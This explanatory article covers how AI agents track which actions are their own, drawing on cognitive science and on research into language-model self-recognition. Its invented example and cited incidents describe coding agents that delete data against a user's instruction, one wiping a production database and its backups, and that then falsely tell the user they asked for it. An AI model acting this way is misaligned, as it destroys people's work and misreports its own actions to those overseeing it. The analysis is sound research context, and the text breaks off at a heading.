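# How AI agents track which actions are their own, and what this means for responsibility

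## What influence, agency, authorship and responsibility mean here

An AI agent is a computer program that works on a task over many steps, choosing each action and carrying it out through other software. Most agents now run on a language model, a system that generates text piece by piece. They work from a written record that contains their own earlier words alongside those of users, other programs and sometimes other agents. An agent may or may not be able to tell which of those words, and which of the actions that followed, were its own. Cognitive scientists have long studied this ability in people. The subject is newer for artificial systems, and it bears on whom to hold responsible when an agent does damage.

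In an invented example, a small company uses a coding agent to move its customers' orders from an old database table into a new one. The user, a developer called Ana, tells the agent to copy the orders and to leave the old table alone until she has checked the copy. After some hours, the record of the job is too long for the agent to handle, so the agent writes a summary and continues from that. The summary lists "Delete the old orders table" under "next steps" but omits Ana's condition. The software that runs the agent files the summary among the user's messages, so the agent treats the line as an order from Ana and deletes the table, including two hundred orders that the copy had missed. When Ana protests, the agent replies that she asked for it.

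In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, the developer Gareth Dwyer describes how Anthropic's coding agent wrote "Please deploy" to itself, acted on that message by publishing a draft full of typos, and then told Dwyer that he had written it. In April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted a software company's production database and its backups with a single call.

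Four questions about Ana's table are easy to confuse. What caused the deletion? Was the agent acting, or was something merely happening in the software? Was the deletion the agent's own act, given that the instruction seemed to be Ana's? And who should answer for the lost orders? Answering one question doesn't settle the next. A timer that wipes a table at midnight causes a deletion, but hardly anyone would call it an agent. A clerk who shreds a file on a forged instruction acts and causes the loss, yet we might put most of the blame on the forger. In Ana's case, the same system produced the instruction and carried it out, although nobody forged anything.

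### How a model's words come back to it

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes text as input. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short strings, often a word or part of a word, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. The model then estimates how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If the text so far ends in "Delete the old orders", the model might give "table" a probability of 0.7 and "after" a probability of 0.1, so the software will usually draw "table".

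A model's earlier output reaches it as input, just as anyone else's words do. The text a model can read at a given moment is its context window, which has a maximum size. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which describes OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explains that the window has to hold both input and output. A token carries no mark of origin, so any clue to where it came from must lie in the surrounding text or in the way the model processes it.

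A model trained only to predict the next token will continue any text in any voice. Developers therefore give it further training, called post-training, to make it an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Assistants also depend on turn labels, markers in the context window that show whether a passage comes from the system (the operator's standing instructions), the user, the assistant or a tool. One contributor to *Edward James Young's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, uses a short conversation with the model Qwen 3 to show that, without these labels, the model would receive undivided text with no sign that it was a conversation, and might well continue in the user's voice.

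The labels also determine a passage's rank. In OpenAI's format, according to Bolin, the system's label gives a passage the most weight, followed by the developer's, the user's and the assistant's. "Delete the old orders table" therefore rose in rank when it moved from the assistant's label to the user's.

Software outside the model applies the labels, and it can apply them to anything. In the format described in Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a developer can send the earlier turns of a conversation with each request, including assistant turns containing words the model never produced. A prefill is text that someone else writes as the start of the model's reply, or in place of it. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for the Greek name for the sun and offers three choices, the developer begins the assistant's answer with "The best answer is (", and the model continues from the open bracket.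 Some of Anthropic's models do not support this, and for those the service returns an error. The user label also covers more than the user's words, since a tool's result goes back to the model inside a user message, in a block of its own type.

A model becomes an agent when it can act through tools. It cannot delete a table itself. It writes a request in an agreed format, and a surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, runs it. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of 2026 course slides from UT Austin, stresses that nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the request. The harness then adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model writes a closing message to the user instead of another request. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of requests before it hands control back to the user, enough to exhaust the window.

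Agents therefore need some kind of memory. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes several arrangements. The service can clear old tool results and leave a placeholder, or the model can save notes to files and look them up later. In a third arrangement, compaction, the model summarises the whole conversation once it passes a threshold (100,000 tokens by default), and the summary replaces the history. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent that has analysed 52 files continues from a summary of two or three thousand tokens, including a heading for next steps, as if it were the original record.

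In that example the summary carries the assistant's label, but other set-ups differ. In Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers who run their own summariser send the result back as a message of their own. sam-saffron-jarvis (2026), a GitHub user who read Codex's open-source code, reports in *Codex Compression (Compaction)* that when Codex runs on another company's model, it stores the summary under the user's label, with a preface that credits it to another language model. Ana's harness did much the same but left out the preface.

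### Influence, agency and authorship

A system has causal influence on an output if the output would have been different, or less likely, had the system's state or choice been different. The definition includes "less likely" because a model draws its tokens at random, so the same input can lead to different outputs. Suppose the chance that the agent issues the deletion command is 90% when the line appears under the user's label, 5% when it appears under the assistant's, and close to zero when the summary doesn't contain the line. Then the user's label raised the chance by 85 percentage points compared with the assistant's, and the line itself also influenced the deletion. The agent had influence both when it wrote the line and when it wrote the command hours later. The harness had influence through the label, and so did Ana, whose login let the agent delete tables even though she had told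 it to leave this one alone. Since several parties can influence the same output, having influence does not single out any one of them.

Agency is the capacity to select actions that bring about outcomes and to change those actions when conditions change. In the widest philosophical sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains, anything that brings about a change in something else is an agent. In the usual narrow sense, only a being that acts intentionally is an agent, and the standard theory explains intentional action by the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions. A definition between these two is more useful for software. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) offers one, called functional agency. A system has functional agency if it generates actions towards an objective using information from its environment,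 represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. The objective may come from someone else. Functional agency comes in degrees. A thermostat lacks it because its thresholds stay fixed. A language model adapts to the text it is given without any change to its parameters, the numbers fixed in training.

By that standard Ana's agent was acting. It picked a command that suited the goal, and it could have tried another if the database had refused. The mislabelled order makes no difference, just as a forged one would not stop the clerk from acting. Whether the agent has beliefs or intentions remains open, and some philosophers hold that simple organisms exercise agency without mental representations. If it makes sense to speak of the agent's intentions, they cover only part of what it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a person who turns on a light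 and thereby alerts a burglar. The event is intentional when described as turning on the light and unintentional when described as alerting the burglar. Similarly, the agent would have meant to carry out Ana's instruction but not to destroy the only copy of two hundred orders.

A system is the author of an output when the output came from its own processing and matches what it was set to produce, rather than being inserted or dictated from outside. "Set to produce" refers to what the system's own state was leading to, not what its user wanted, since otherwise no mistake would have an author. The agent was the author of both the line in the summary and the deletion command. If a developer had typed that command into the assistant's turn as a prefill, the agent would not have been its author, even though the context window could have looked exactly the same. But Ana dictated nothing, and the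 order that seemed to come from outside had come from the agent, so the deletion was its own act at both steps.

Self-ascribed authorship is a system's own judgment, right or wrong, that an output was its own. Ana's agent failed to make that judgment about the line in the summary, which was its own. It could also have made the opposite mistake and claimed a prefilled sentence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes a similar distinction for people, between the facts of agency (who did what), the sense of agency (the experience of causing an action and its effects), and the judgments people form about the facts. Authorship belongs with the facts and self-ascribed authorship with the judgments, and neither depends on whether a language model experiences anything.

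A self-model is an internal representation that a system has of itself and uses to predict, choose or report. Ana's agent would have one if it internally represented that it was the assistant on this job, had written the summary and lacked permission to delete, and if this affected what it did next. A sentence in its instructions such as "You are a careful coding assistant" is text about the system, and it becomes part of a self-model only if the model forms a representation from it and uses that representation.

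### Three kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsible", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* applies them to computers. Three kinds of responsibility matter for Ana's table.

A person or thing is causally responsible for an outcome if it helped bring the outcome about. Causal responsibility does not require fault, so a storm can be causally responsible for a power cut.

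A party is morally responsible for an outcome if others may fairly praise or blame it for that outcome. To be responsible, the party must have what Hart called capacity, which is the ability to understand what the relevant norms require, reason about them and control its conduct accordingly.

A party is legally responsible for an outcome if the law makes it bear the consequences, such as paying damages or being punished. The law typically requires fault, meaning intent or negligence, but under strict liability a party may have to pay even if it was not at fault.

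These kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties. The agent, the harness and Ana are all causally responsible for the deletion. It is disputable whether the agent has the capacity that Hart described, and whether moral responsibility also requires knowing that the act was one's own. Legal responsibility might fall on the company that built the harness, even if nobody there deserves much blame. The split is older than AI agents. According to the encyclopedia, Helen Nissenbaum observed that with complex computer systems, the person at fault, a programmer or designer, is typically not the person whose use of the system caused the harm.

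### Why "stable" matters

A system can track some of its influence without a stable representation of itself as author. Tracking influence means registering which outcomes depended on one's own state or choices, and distinguishing them from outcomes others brought about. A program can log every line it writes and every command it sends, and an agent that consulted such a log would have found "Delete the old orders table" among its own entries. People can disagree about whether the log belongs to the agent or to the harness around it, but either way nothing in it represents an author.

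The question includes the word "stable" because a model may represent an author in one context and not in another. If someone had asked Ana's agent who proposed deleting the table just after it wrote the summary, the line would still have been under the assistant's label, and the agent could have answered correctly. After the harness moved the line under the user's label, the same model, with the same parameters, named Ana. If it represented an author both times, that representation changed with the label.

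A single model also runs as many instances at once, each handling a conversation or task in its own context window, and a summary carries work from one window to the next. Harnesses describe this handoff to the model differently. Anthropic's default prompt asks for a summary that will allow "you (or another instance of yourself)" to resume the work, whereas the Codex preface refers to a different model. A model could have a usable representation of whoever is writing the current reply, but one that doesn't cover a summary it wrote an hour ago. For the representation to count as stable, the model would have to keep using it when the labels, the window or the task change.

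How much stability a system needs probably depends on what it has to keep track of. It may need very little to notice that someone has inserted a word into its current reply. But a representation that lasts for only one reply would not help it answer, a week later, for a table it deleted in a context window that no longer exists.

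## Telling what one has caused by predicting it

A log can show which actions were a system's own, but people can tell which actions are theirs without one. A man knows whether he lifted his arm or a physiotherapist lifted it for him, even if the arm follows the same path. One long-standing explanation is that the brain predicts what its commands will do and compares the prediction with what happens. Small artificial systems can do the same, so they can be used to study how little a system needs to represent about itself to do this.

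### The comparator model

The psychologist James Moore describes the comparator model in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (2016). The model grew out of research on how the brain controls movement. Suppose a woman reaches for a cup 10 cm to the right of her hand. The desired state is her hand 10 cm further right, and her motor system computes a command to the muscles to get it there. The brain keeps a copy of this command, called the efference copy. A forward model, which maps commands to their likely consequences, uses the copy to predict where the hand will end up and how the movement will look and feel. As the arm moves, the brain compares signals from the eyes and joints with the prediction. If they match, the woman feels that she made the movement; otherwise she doesn't.

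The error is the difference between the predicted and actual movement. If her hand has moved 10.5 cm instead of the predicted 10 cm, the error is 0.5 cm. If it has moved 18 cm, the error is 8 cm. How small the error must be to count as a match depends on how accurate the predictions usually are. If her reaches normally depart from the prediction with a standard deviation of 1 cm, an error of 0.5 cm is ordinary and the movement counts as hers. An error of 8 cm is eight standard deviations, so something besides her command must have moved the hand, perhaps a colleague who knocked her elbow. If the standard deviation were 5 cm, an 8 cm error would not settle whether something else had moved it. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*, a review of human–machine interaction, describes the sense of agency as graded, weakening as the mismatch grows.

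The brain also compares the predicted state with the desired one, which lets it correct a bad command without waiting for the senses. The comparison that matters for agency has some experimental support. For example, people feel a touch less strongly when they produce it themselves, which can explain why they cannot tickle themselves.

Nothing in this sequence has to represent "I". The copy exists only in the brain that issued the command, so a match is evidence that that brain caused the movement. A match can be misleading, since a push that happened to move the hand exactly 10 cm at the right moment would also produce one.

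### Inferring authorship afterwards

In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), the psychologists Wegner and Wheatley proposed a different source for the feeling. They ask the reader to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day, thinking that a certain branch is about to move, and then seeing it move. If this happened twice, most people would feel that they were somehow moving the branch. On Wegner and Wheatley's account, people are in the same position with their own limbs. Unconscious processes produce both the action and the thought about it. A person who notices the thought and then the action infers that the thought caused the action.

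The inference that one's thought caused an action depends on three conditions. The thought must come shortly before the action (priority), it must fit the action (consistency), and no other cause may be apparent (exclusivity). For example, someone who thinks of a branch moving just before it moves may feel that they moved it, but not if they see a lumberjack shaking the tree.

To test priority, Wegner and Wheatley sat each of 51 students opposite a confederate who was secretly working with the experimenters. Both rested their fingers on a board mounted on a computer mouse and steered a cursor around a picture of about 50 small objects. Every half-minute or so they stopped, and the student rated from 0 to 100 how much they personally had intended the stop. The student also heard words through headphones, such as "swan". On four trials, the experimenters had told the confederate to force a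 stop on the object named. When the word came just before the forced stop, students could believe that they had intended it. Even stops that the students made freely scored only 56 on average, according to *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*.

People also make the opposite mistake. In another experiment that Wegner and Wheatley describe, students heard easy yes-or-no questions and pressed the answer keys on behalf of a confederate, whose supposed muscle movements they were trying to sense. The confederate heard no questions and made no relevant movements. The students got 87% of the answers right, yet attributed 37% of the influence on those answers to the confederate. Another plausible cause was enough to weaken their sense that the answers were their own. The user's label on the summary may have affected Ana's agent in a similar way, by suggesting someone else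 who could have written the line.

Neither account explains all the evidence. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* (2026) points out that an inference made afterwards does not easily explain why a self-produced touch feels weaker. The comparator does not easily explain why a student claims to have caused a stop that somebody else forced. Moore and others therefore proposed that people combine several cues and give most weight to the most reliable.

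The main support comes from intentional binding, in which a voluntary act and its effect seem closer together in time than they were. In one experiment that Moore reports, pressing a key sometimes produced a tone. When a tone was likely, the perceived time of the key press shifted even on trials without one, so prediction alone was enough to cause the shift. When a tone was unlikely, the shift occurred only if the tone sounded, which means the brain adjusted the timing afterward.

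Moore also notes that the feeling of control and the explicit judgment about who did something can conflict. Someone alone in a room who puts down a bag and then hears an unexpected crash may feel no control over the crash but still conclude "that must have been me".

### Ownership without agency

Shaun Gallagher's *Philosophical conceptions of the self* (2000) distinguishes the sense of ownership, the feeling that something is happening to oneself, from the sense of agency, the feeling of making it happen. In ordinary voluntary action, people have both. A person pushed from behind, however, feels that their own body is moving but not that they are moving it.

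Thought insertion, a symptom of schizophrenia, seems to separate the sense of ownership from the sense of agency within a person's own mind. One patient whom Gallagher quotes said of certain thoughts, "They come from this chap, Chris. They're his thoughts." The patient was aware of the thoughts as occurring in his own mind but took someone else to be producing them, which Gallagher reads as ownership without agency.

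Some philosophers reject the usual accounts of thought insertion, which treat it as a loss of the sense of agency. Billon (2011), in *Does consciousness entail subjectivity?*, observes that the usual accounts take this view because it preserves a principle philosophers are reluctant to give up, that we necessarily experience our conscious thoughts as our own. A patient who says that a thought is "not mine" may mean it literally. Gallagher (2015), in *Relations Between Agency and Ownership in the Case of Schizophrenic Thought Insertion*, replies that the critics use a more demanding notion of ownership, which itself depends on the sense of agency. The dispute is partly about the word "mine". On either view, patients produce thoughts and disclaim them, so people can fail to recognise what they have produced as their own even when nothing has come in from outside.

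### Whether thoughts need a comparator

The psychologist Christopher Frith explained such symptoms by extending the comparator from movement to thought. If thinking is a kind of action, the brain could use a copy of the intention to think to predict the thought, then check the thought against the prediction. If that check failed, a person's own thought would seem alien. There is some evidence that the patients have trouble with the same check for movement. In one early experiment, which Moore describes, people made hand movements while watching a gloved hand on a screen that was either their own or an experimenter's. When the experimenter made the same movement, patients with schizophrenia made more mistakes than other participants about whose hand it was, especially patients who felt that outside forces controlled their actions.

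*An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* (Lukitsch, 2025) discusses several objections to extending the account to thought. I can predict a hand movement without moving my hand, but to predict that I will think about rain is already to think about rain. An intention to think would also need an earlier intention behind it, and so on without end. Nobody predicts unbidden thoughts, such as a tune or a name that comes to mind, yet few people suppose that somebody else put them there. Gallagher added that the check would have no use for thoughts. Other people can move my arm, so it is useful to know who moved it, but under normal conditions nobody else can produce thoughts in my head.

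One reply is to apply the model only to inner speech, as *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations* does. Inner speech is the silent talking that takes up as much as a quarter of conscious mental life. If it uses the same motor processes as speaking aloud, there is a command to copy. This narrower claim leaves out thoughts that do not take the form of speech.

Lukitsch's own reply is to change the model so that a single representation serves as both command and prediction. It begins as a vague sense of where a thought is heading and sharpens into the thought itself. Predicting the thought and thinking it are then stages of one process, which removes the regress. On this account, an unbidden thought causes a brief error that the system absorbs, and the thought feels alien only if the error persists. But the prediction is no longer independent of the thought, so it is harder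 to see how comparing the two could reveal a thought that actually came from elsewhere.

Gallagher's point about usefulness does not apply to language models, because a check on the source of text would help them detect prefills and mislabelled summaries. A model could base this check on how unlikely it predicted each token to be, or on a comparison between its output and a stored intention.

### Two predictors and a subtraction

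An artificial comparator needs some standard for how small an error has to be. One solution is to compare its error with that of a second predictor that doesn't receive the motor command. *Agency emerges from asymmetric access to motor information* studies a system of this kind, in which both predictors receive the same sensory input. The agency index is the error of the predictor without the command minus the error of the predictor with it. A positive index means that the command improved the prediction, which suggests that the sensation depended on it.

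Suppose, for example, that a sensor reading is the sum of the effect of the system's own command, which varies randomly with a variance of 4, and noise from the world, which has a variance of 1. The predictor without the command can anticipate neither, so its average squared error is 5. The other predictor uses the command to subtract its effect, which leaves an average squared error of 1. The index is 5 − 1 = 4.

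If both predictors had the command, both errors would be 1, and if neither had it, both would be 5. The index would be 0 in either case. The paper's main result is that the index gives no basis for attribution when both predictors have the same information, however good their predictions are.

The predictor with the command must also have the right delay between command and effect. If the push comes later than predicted, the predictor subtracts the wrong push. When successive commands are unrelated, its error rises to 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, from the real push, the wrong push and the noise. The index becomes 5 − 9 = −4, and the system attributes its own effect to the world. When commands change slowly, a slightly outdated push still resembles the right one, so the sign changes only at a longer delay. The simulations in the paper show a critical delay beyond which attribution fails. People also tend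 to attribute their own effect to an outside source when it arrives unexpectedly late, as *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* notes.

The only thing that distinguishes "mine" from "not mine" is a connection that one predictor has and the other lacks. Neither predictor represents the system as an author.

### A network that used its actions without recording them

In *From Prediction to Self* (June 2026), the independent researcher Ye tested how far such a system gets on its own. Ye used a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. The network had a state of 192 numbers, and its task was to predict the next values of four noisy, wave-like input channels. Ye then let it act. At each step the network computed a number from its state, and double that number went into the first channel. Its actions did not affect the other three channels.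 For a control network, Ye replaced the actions with random noise that had the same mean, variance and correlation from step to step.

When Ye disconnected the action for 2,000 steps, the acting network recovered to 74.8% of its baseline accuracy and the control to 57.2%. Ye takes the gap as a sign that the acting network had implicitly learned which changes it caused. The result is only suggestive, partly because Ye reports a single representative run for this and most other figures. A network whose actions follow from its own state may also be able to predict their effects from that state, whether or not it separates itself from the world.

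Ye then tested whether the network also represented that it was acting, using a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a network's internal state. A probe trained to read "I am acting" was right only 70% of the time, and Ye attributes even this accuracy to the current input, where the action is still visible. In a stricter test, covering the 50 steps after the actions stopped, the probe identified "recently acted" in only 12.3% of cases, although Ye had trained the network specifically to hold that information. Strengthening the action added 1.9 percentage points. A more complex probe did worse, at 1.4%.

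The probe's success rate rose to 56.5% when Ye gave the network a fifth input, a fading average of the size of the network's own recent actions. This input was in effect a small log. Without it, the network could compensate for its actions while keeping almost no readable trace of them.

Ye used a different set-up to test whether a representation of acting would last. Ye trained an acting network and a control to encode whether an action was under way, which they did with 95.3% and 91.9% accuracy respectively. Ye then removed the training signal and ran both for 5,000 more steps. The acting network's accuracy was still 94.9%, while the control's fell to 53.9%, close to chance. Ye concludes that a system keeps a representation of itself only while it is useful for prediction. But Ye had frozen the networks' weights for those steps, so an encoding's usefulness could not have preserved it through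 further learning. The results show that the acting network's encoding kept working without correction and the control's did not.

Ye also measured the network with two predictors, using nearly the same index, called "agency gain". Training the network to maximise the gain directly made its action settle at a nearly constant value, and the gain disappeared. The predictor without the command can learn a constant push, so the index registers only actions that vary. A heater that never switches off would score zero even though it warms the room. The network was also poor at recognising when another agent had acted, with a detection rate below 3%. That would be a serious weakness in a coding agent that shares files with other agents.

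### Influence an agent could have

The agency index concerns effects that actions actually had. Empowerment measures the influence an agent could have from where it stands. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines it as the maximum mutual information between a sequence of actions and the state that follows. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the maximum runs over all the ways of choosing the actions. For a single action A taken in state s and leading to state S′, the formula is:

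E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

A robot on an open grid that can step north, south, east or west can reach four squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Two steps allow 16 sequences but lead to only nine different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. If walls surround it, every action leaves it where it is and its empowerment is 0. Noise also reduces empowerment, so a robot that can only go left or right has about 0.53 bits instead of 1 if its wheels take it the wrong way one time in ten. Empowerment also depends on whether the agent fixes its sequence in advance or can react along the way. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which credits the measure to Klyubin and colleagues, shows that an agent that can react has at least as much empowerment.

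A robot's empowerment doesn't show who moved it yesterday. An engineer can calculate empowerment from outside the robot, and a robot that has never moved has as much of it as one that has moved.

Contingency awareness, the recognition that some of what an agent observes depends on its actions and some does not, is closer to attribution. Bellemare, Veness and Bowling studied it in 2012 in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, using Atari video games. In such a game, the player's ship moves with the joystick while the asteroids drift by themselves. In 2019 Choi and colleagues trained a network to work out from successive frames which action the agent had taken. To do this, the network had to attend to the part of the screen that the agent controlled, usually its character, and it learned to do so without anyone labelling which character was the agent's. This skill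 may be only a first step toward a sense of agency. *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (2020), a survey, reports the view that infants need to be able to predict the results of their actions to develop a sense of agency, but that this ability is not enough.

More recent work uses influence as a training aim and as a measurement. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) treats empowerment as a sign of how well prepared an agent is, since seeking it leads an agent towards states from which it can do more. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies the idea to agents that work in text and have no ship on a screen to find. It uses their written records to estimate how much their choices reveal about later states. The estimate is based on the choices the agent tends to make, not the best ones it could make.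 Those choices depend on the agent's instructions and memory as well as on the model, so the figure describes the whole set-up. A high score for Ana's agent would show that its commands influenced the database, but the agent might still be unable to identify those commands as its own.

### Causing more and claiming less

People can also register a causal link without claiming the outcome to the same degree. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) asked volunteers to stop a growing circle by pressing a key before it turned red. Volunteers lost fewer points the longer they waited, but lost the most if the circle turned red. They worked either alone or with "Bobby", a smiling avatar that they believed could also stop the circle, and which was programmed to respond on 30% of trials. A tone sounded when the circle stopped, and the circle changed colour shortly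 afterwards. Volunteers then held down a key for as long as they thought the gap between the tone and the colour change had lasted, and rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. A shorter estimate meant stronger binding, the implicit measure of agency. The analysis of the two working conditions included only trials on which the volunteer had acted.

In the first experiment, which analysed 123 people, estimates of the gap averaged 0.98 of its true length when people worked alone and 0.91 when they worked with Bobby. Shorter estimates are usually taken as a sign of a stronger sense of control, but people's ratings of their control also fell, from 68.7 to 63.5. In the second experiment, with 102 people, the estimates fell from 0.89 to 0.84 and the ratings from 71.6 to 62.0. When Bobby could only watch, the ratings stayed close to those for working alone.

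Le and colleagues suggest that binding reflects how strongly the brain represents the link between action and effect, while the ratings reflect how people consciously assign responsibility. A partner who might have acted gives people a reason to claim less responsibility for the outcome, even when they pressed the key themselves.

The drop in rated control is well supported, but the evidence for the change in binding is weaker. The combined binding data from both experiments were only about three times more likely if there was a real difference than if there was none. In the second experiment, binding did not differ reliably between an active Bobby and one who only watched. Researchers also dispute whether binding measures agency at all, since it can appear between causally linked events that nobody intended. The volunteers rated their control, so any conclusion about responsibility is an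 interpretation.

If that interpretation is right, people judge whether they caused something using more than the brain's record of cause and effect, and they can become less sure that they caused it even as that record grows stronger. An agent may therefore deny responsibility for an outcome while still tracking its influence on it, or accept responsibility without having tracked any influence.

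## How language models recognise text they produced

The comparators in robots and small networks check an action as it happens, but a language model often receives its own text later, in a context window where nothing shows who wrote it. If it is asked "Did you write this?" in a new conversation, the model has no record of writing it and must judge from the text alone, roughly like a person who finds an unsigned, typed page and cannot remember typing it.

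A model can also react differently to its own text when nobody asks who wrote it. After post-training, it predicts the next token more confidently when it wrote the preceding text. This added confidence and the model's answers when asked directly about authorship seem to come from different processes, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### Asking a model which text is its own

In a typical test, researchers have a model summarise a news article, then show it the article again in a new conversation. In a paired test, the model sees its own summary beside someone else's and picks the one it wrote, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. In a single-text test, it sees one summary and answers yes or no to whether it wrote it.

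*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three studies from 2024 that reached different conclusions. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models had some ability to tell their own text from that of people and other models, and that further training made them very good at it. This ability was correlated with a preference for their own answers. Laine and colleagues found mixed results, with some models clearly above chance. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent ability, because models chose the answer that seemed best, regardless of who had written it.

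Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, studied how a model recognises its own text. They tested a small, 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta on four collections of text. In paired tests, it could tell its own text from a person's in all four collections, and from other models' text in three. But its texts were often longer than the others, and it used length as a clue. When the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, the model lost most or all of its ability to tell its text from other models'. It could still tell its text from a person's, though usually less well.

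Length may be a legitimate cue for self-recognition. The base model, which is the same model before post-training, also used length, but it mistook its own longer texts for someone else's. The chat model correctly guessed that the longer texts were its own. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the chat model had learned in post-training what its own answers look like, including their length.

The single-text test was harder. The score was how often the model gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the matching human text. The chat model scored 65.8% on continuations of miscellaneous documents, 61.0% and 57.2% on two sets of news summaries, and 52.3% on texts about Wikipedia articles, which was no better than chance. The base model scored between 48.5% and 50.3% on all four datasets. Post-training had therefore given the model a weak ability that the base model lacked.

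Larger models did not do better in a more demanding test. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, write 100 texts each, then asked every model whether it had written each of the 1,000 texts. Each model had written only a tenth of them, so always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82.1% accuracy on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500 words, and none did better than 90%. When asked to pick the writer from a list of the ten models, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing.

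A model with accuracy below 90% may still be able to recognise its own text. A model that said "yes" to 80 of its own 100 texts and to 180 of the other 900 would clearly have some ability, yet its accuracy would be only 80%. The F1 score is fairer here because it combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of its own texts that the model finds. The model in this example would have an F1 score of 44%, and a model that always said "yes" would have 18%. All ten models tested scored below 30%.

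DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never claimed to have written a text, while GLM claimed nearly half of them. In the naming task, 94.0% of guesses on the short texts and 97.7% on the long ones went to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often linked good writing with those two families. In one case, GPT-5 ruled out GPT-5 as the writer, reasoning that GPT-5 had not been released yet. A model can therefore fail these tests for reasons unrelated to style, such as having wrong information about which model it is.

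### A direction that means "mine"

Ackerman and Panickssery also investigated what inside their small model produced its verdicts. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. The researchers took 290 pairs of texts in which the model had correctly judged both the human text and its own. They averaged the activations for the human texts and subtracted this from the average for the model's own texts. The result is a vector that points from "someone else's" to "mine" in the space of activations. They then removed the part of it that reflected answering "A" rather than "B", or "yes" rather than "no".

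Adding this vector to the activations in the middle layers, at the right strength, made the model say it had written every text, including those written by people, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. One prompt showed the model a newspaper passage about election lawsuits and asked who wrote it. The model suggested a journalist without the vector, but answered "I think that I wrote this!" with it. Adding the vector did not make the model say "yes" more often to an unrelated question about people's names, so the vector was not just making the model more likely to agree.

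Two further experiments showed that the vector affects the model's ordinary judgments of authorship. Removing it from the activations cut the share of texts the model claimed as its own from about half to under 30%. Ackerman and Panickssery also added the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged, not to the model's answer. This changed the model's judgment even in paired tests, where it chooses between two texts and never says "mine" or "not mine".

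The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or technically complex, so the vector responds to the kind of writing that post-training encourages. The base model's early layers respond to the same kind of text, but the response correlates with the model's judgement of whether it wrote the text only in the chat model, and only weakly (0.11 to 0.15). Post-training seems to have connected the model's existing sensitivity to style with its claims about itself.

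The vector is arguably part of a self-model, since the model uses this internal representation when it reports on itself. In open-ended conversation, the vector could also make the model use itself as an example or claim to be something it is not. But the vector represents how closely a text resembles the assistant's usual manner, so it could be active for a stranger's cheerful email and inactive for a technical note that the model wrote yesterday.

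Training can also lead a model to claim text that another model wrote. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) gave three models a little further training (fine-tuning) on at most a few hundred examples each. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, learned to claim text by a Qwen model from Alibaba as its own, and it did so even in kinds of test that had not been part of the training. When it then ranked many models' answers by quality, it placed Qwen's an average of 1.14 places higher than it had before fine-tuning.

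### What the activations hold and the answers leave out

A model's activations can contain more information about whether it wrote a text than its answers show. In *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), three models of about 8 billion parameters averaged 39%, 49% and 49% on single-text tests. But their activations differed clearly between their own texts and others'. Zhou and colleagues suggest that much of this information is lost when the model converts its last layer of activations into probabilities for the next token.

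To remedy this, they first collect the final activations for many texts of known authorship, and find the main directions in which activations vary for the model's own texts and for other texts. They classify a new text as the model's own if its activations lie more along the first set of directions. They then edit the activations so that the model's answer matches this classification. Average accuracy rose to 83%, 66% and 88%.

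The researchers' calculation determines who wrote the text, and the model then repeats the result. Their method shows that evidence of who wrote the text exists inside the model, but the model does not learn to use it. Like the small log that Ye gave the acting network, the method makes available information that the system was not using by itself.

In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) used an even simpler tool, a linear classifier, which draws a straight boundary between two groups. They averaged a model's activations over each one- or two-sentence summary and trained the classifier on these averages to separate the model's summaries from those of BBC journalists. For four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the classifier had at least a 98.5% chance of ranking a random summary by the model above a random human one, whether or not its input included the prompt that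 had produced the summary.

It is easier to tell a model's text from a journalist's than from another model's, and a classifier could do the former without any information about which model wrote the text. Zhou and colleagues' method separated Qwen's text from human text with 99.5% accuracy, but from a Llama model's text with only 65.7%.

### Why the tests disagree

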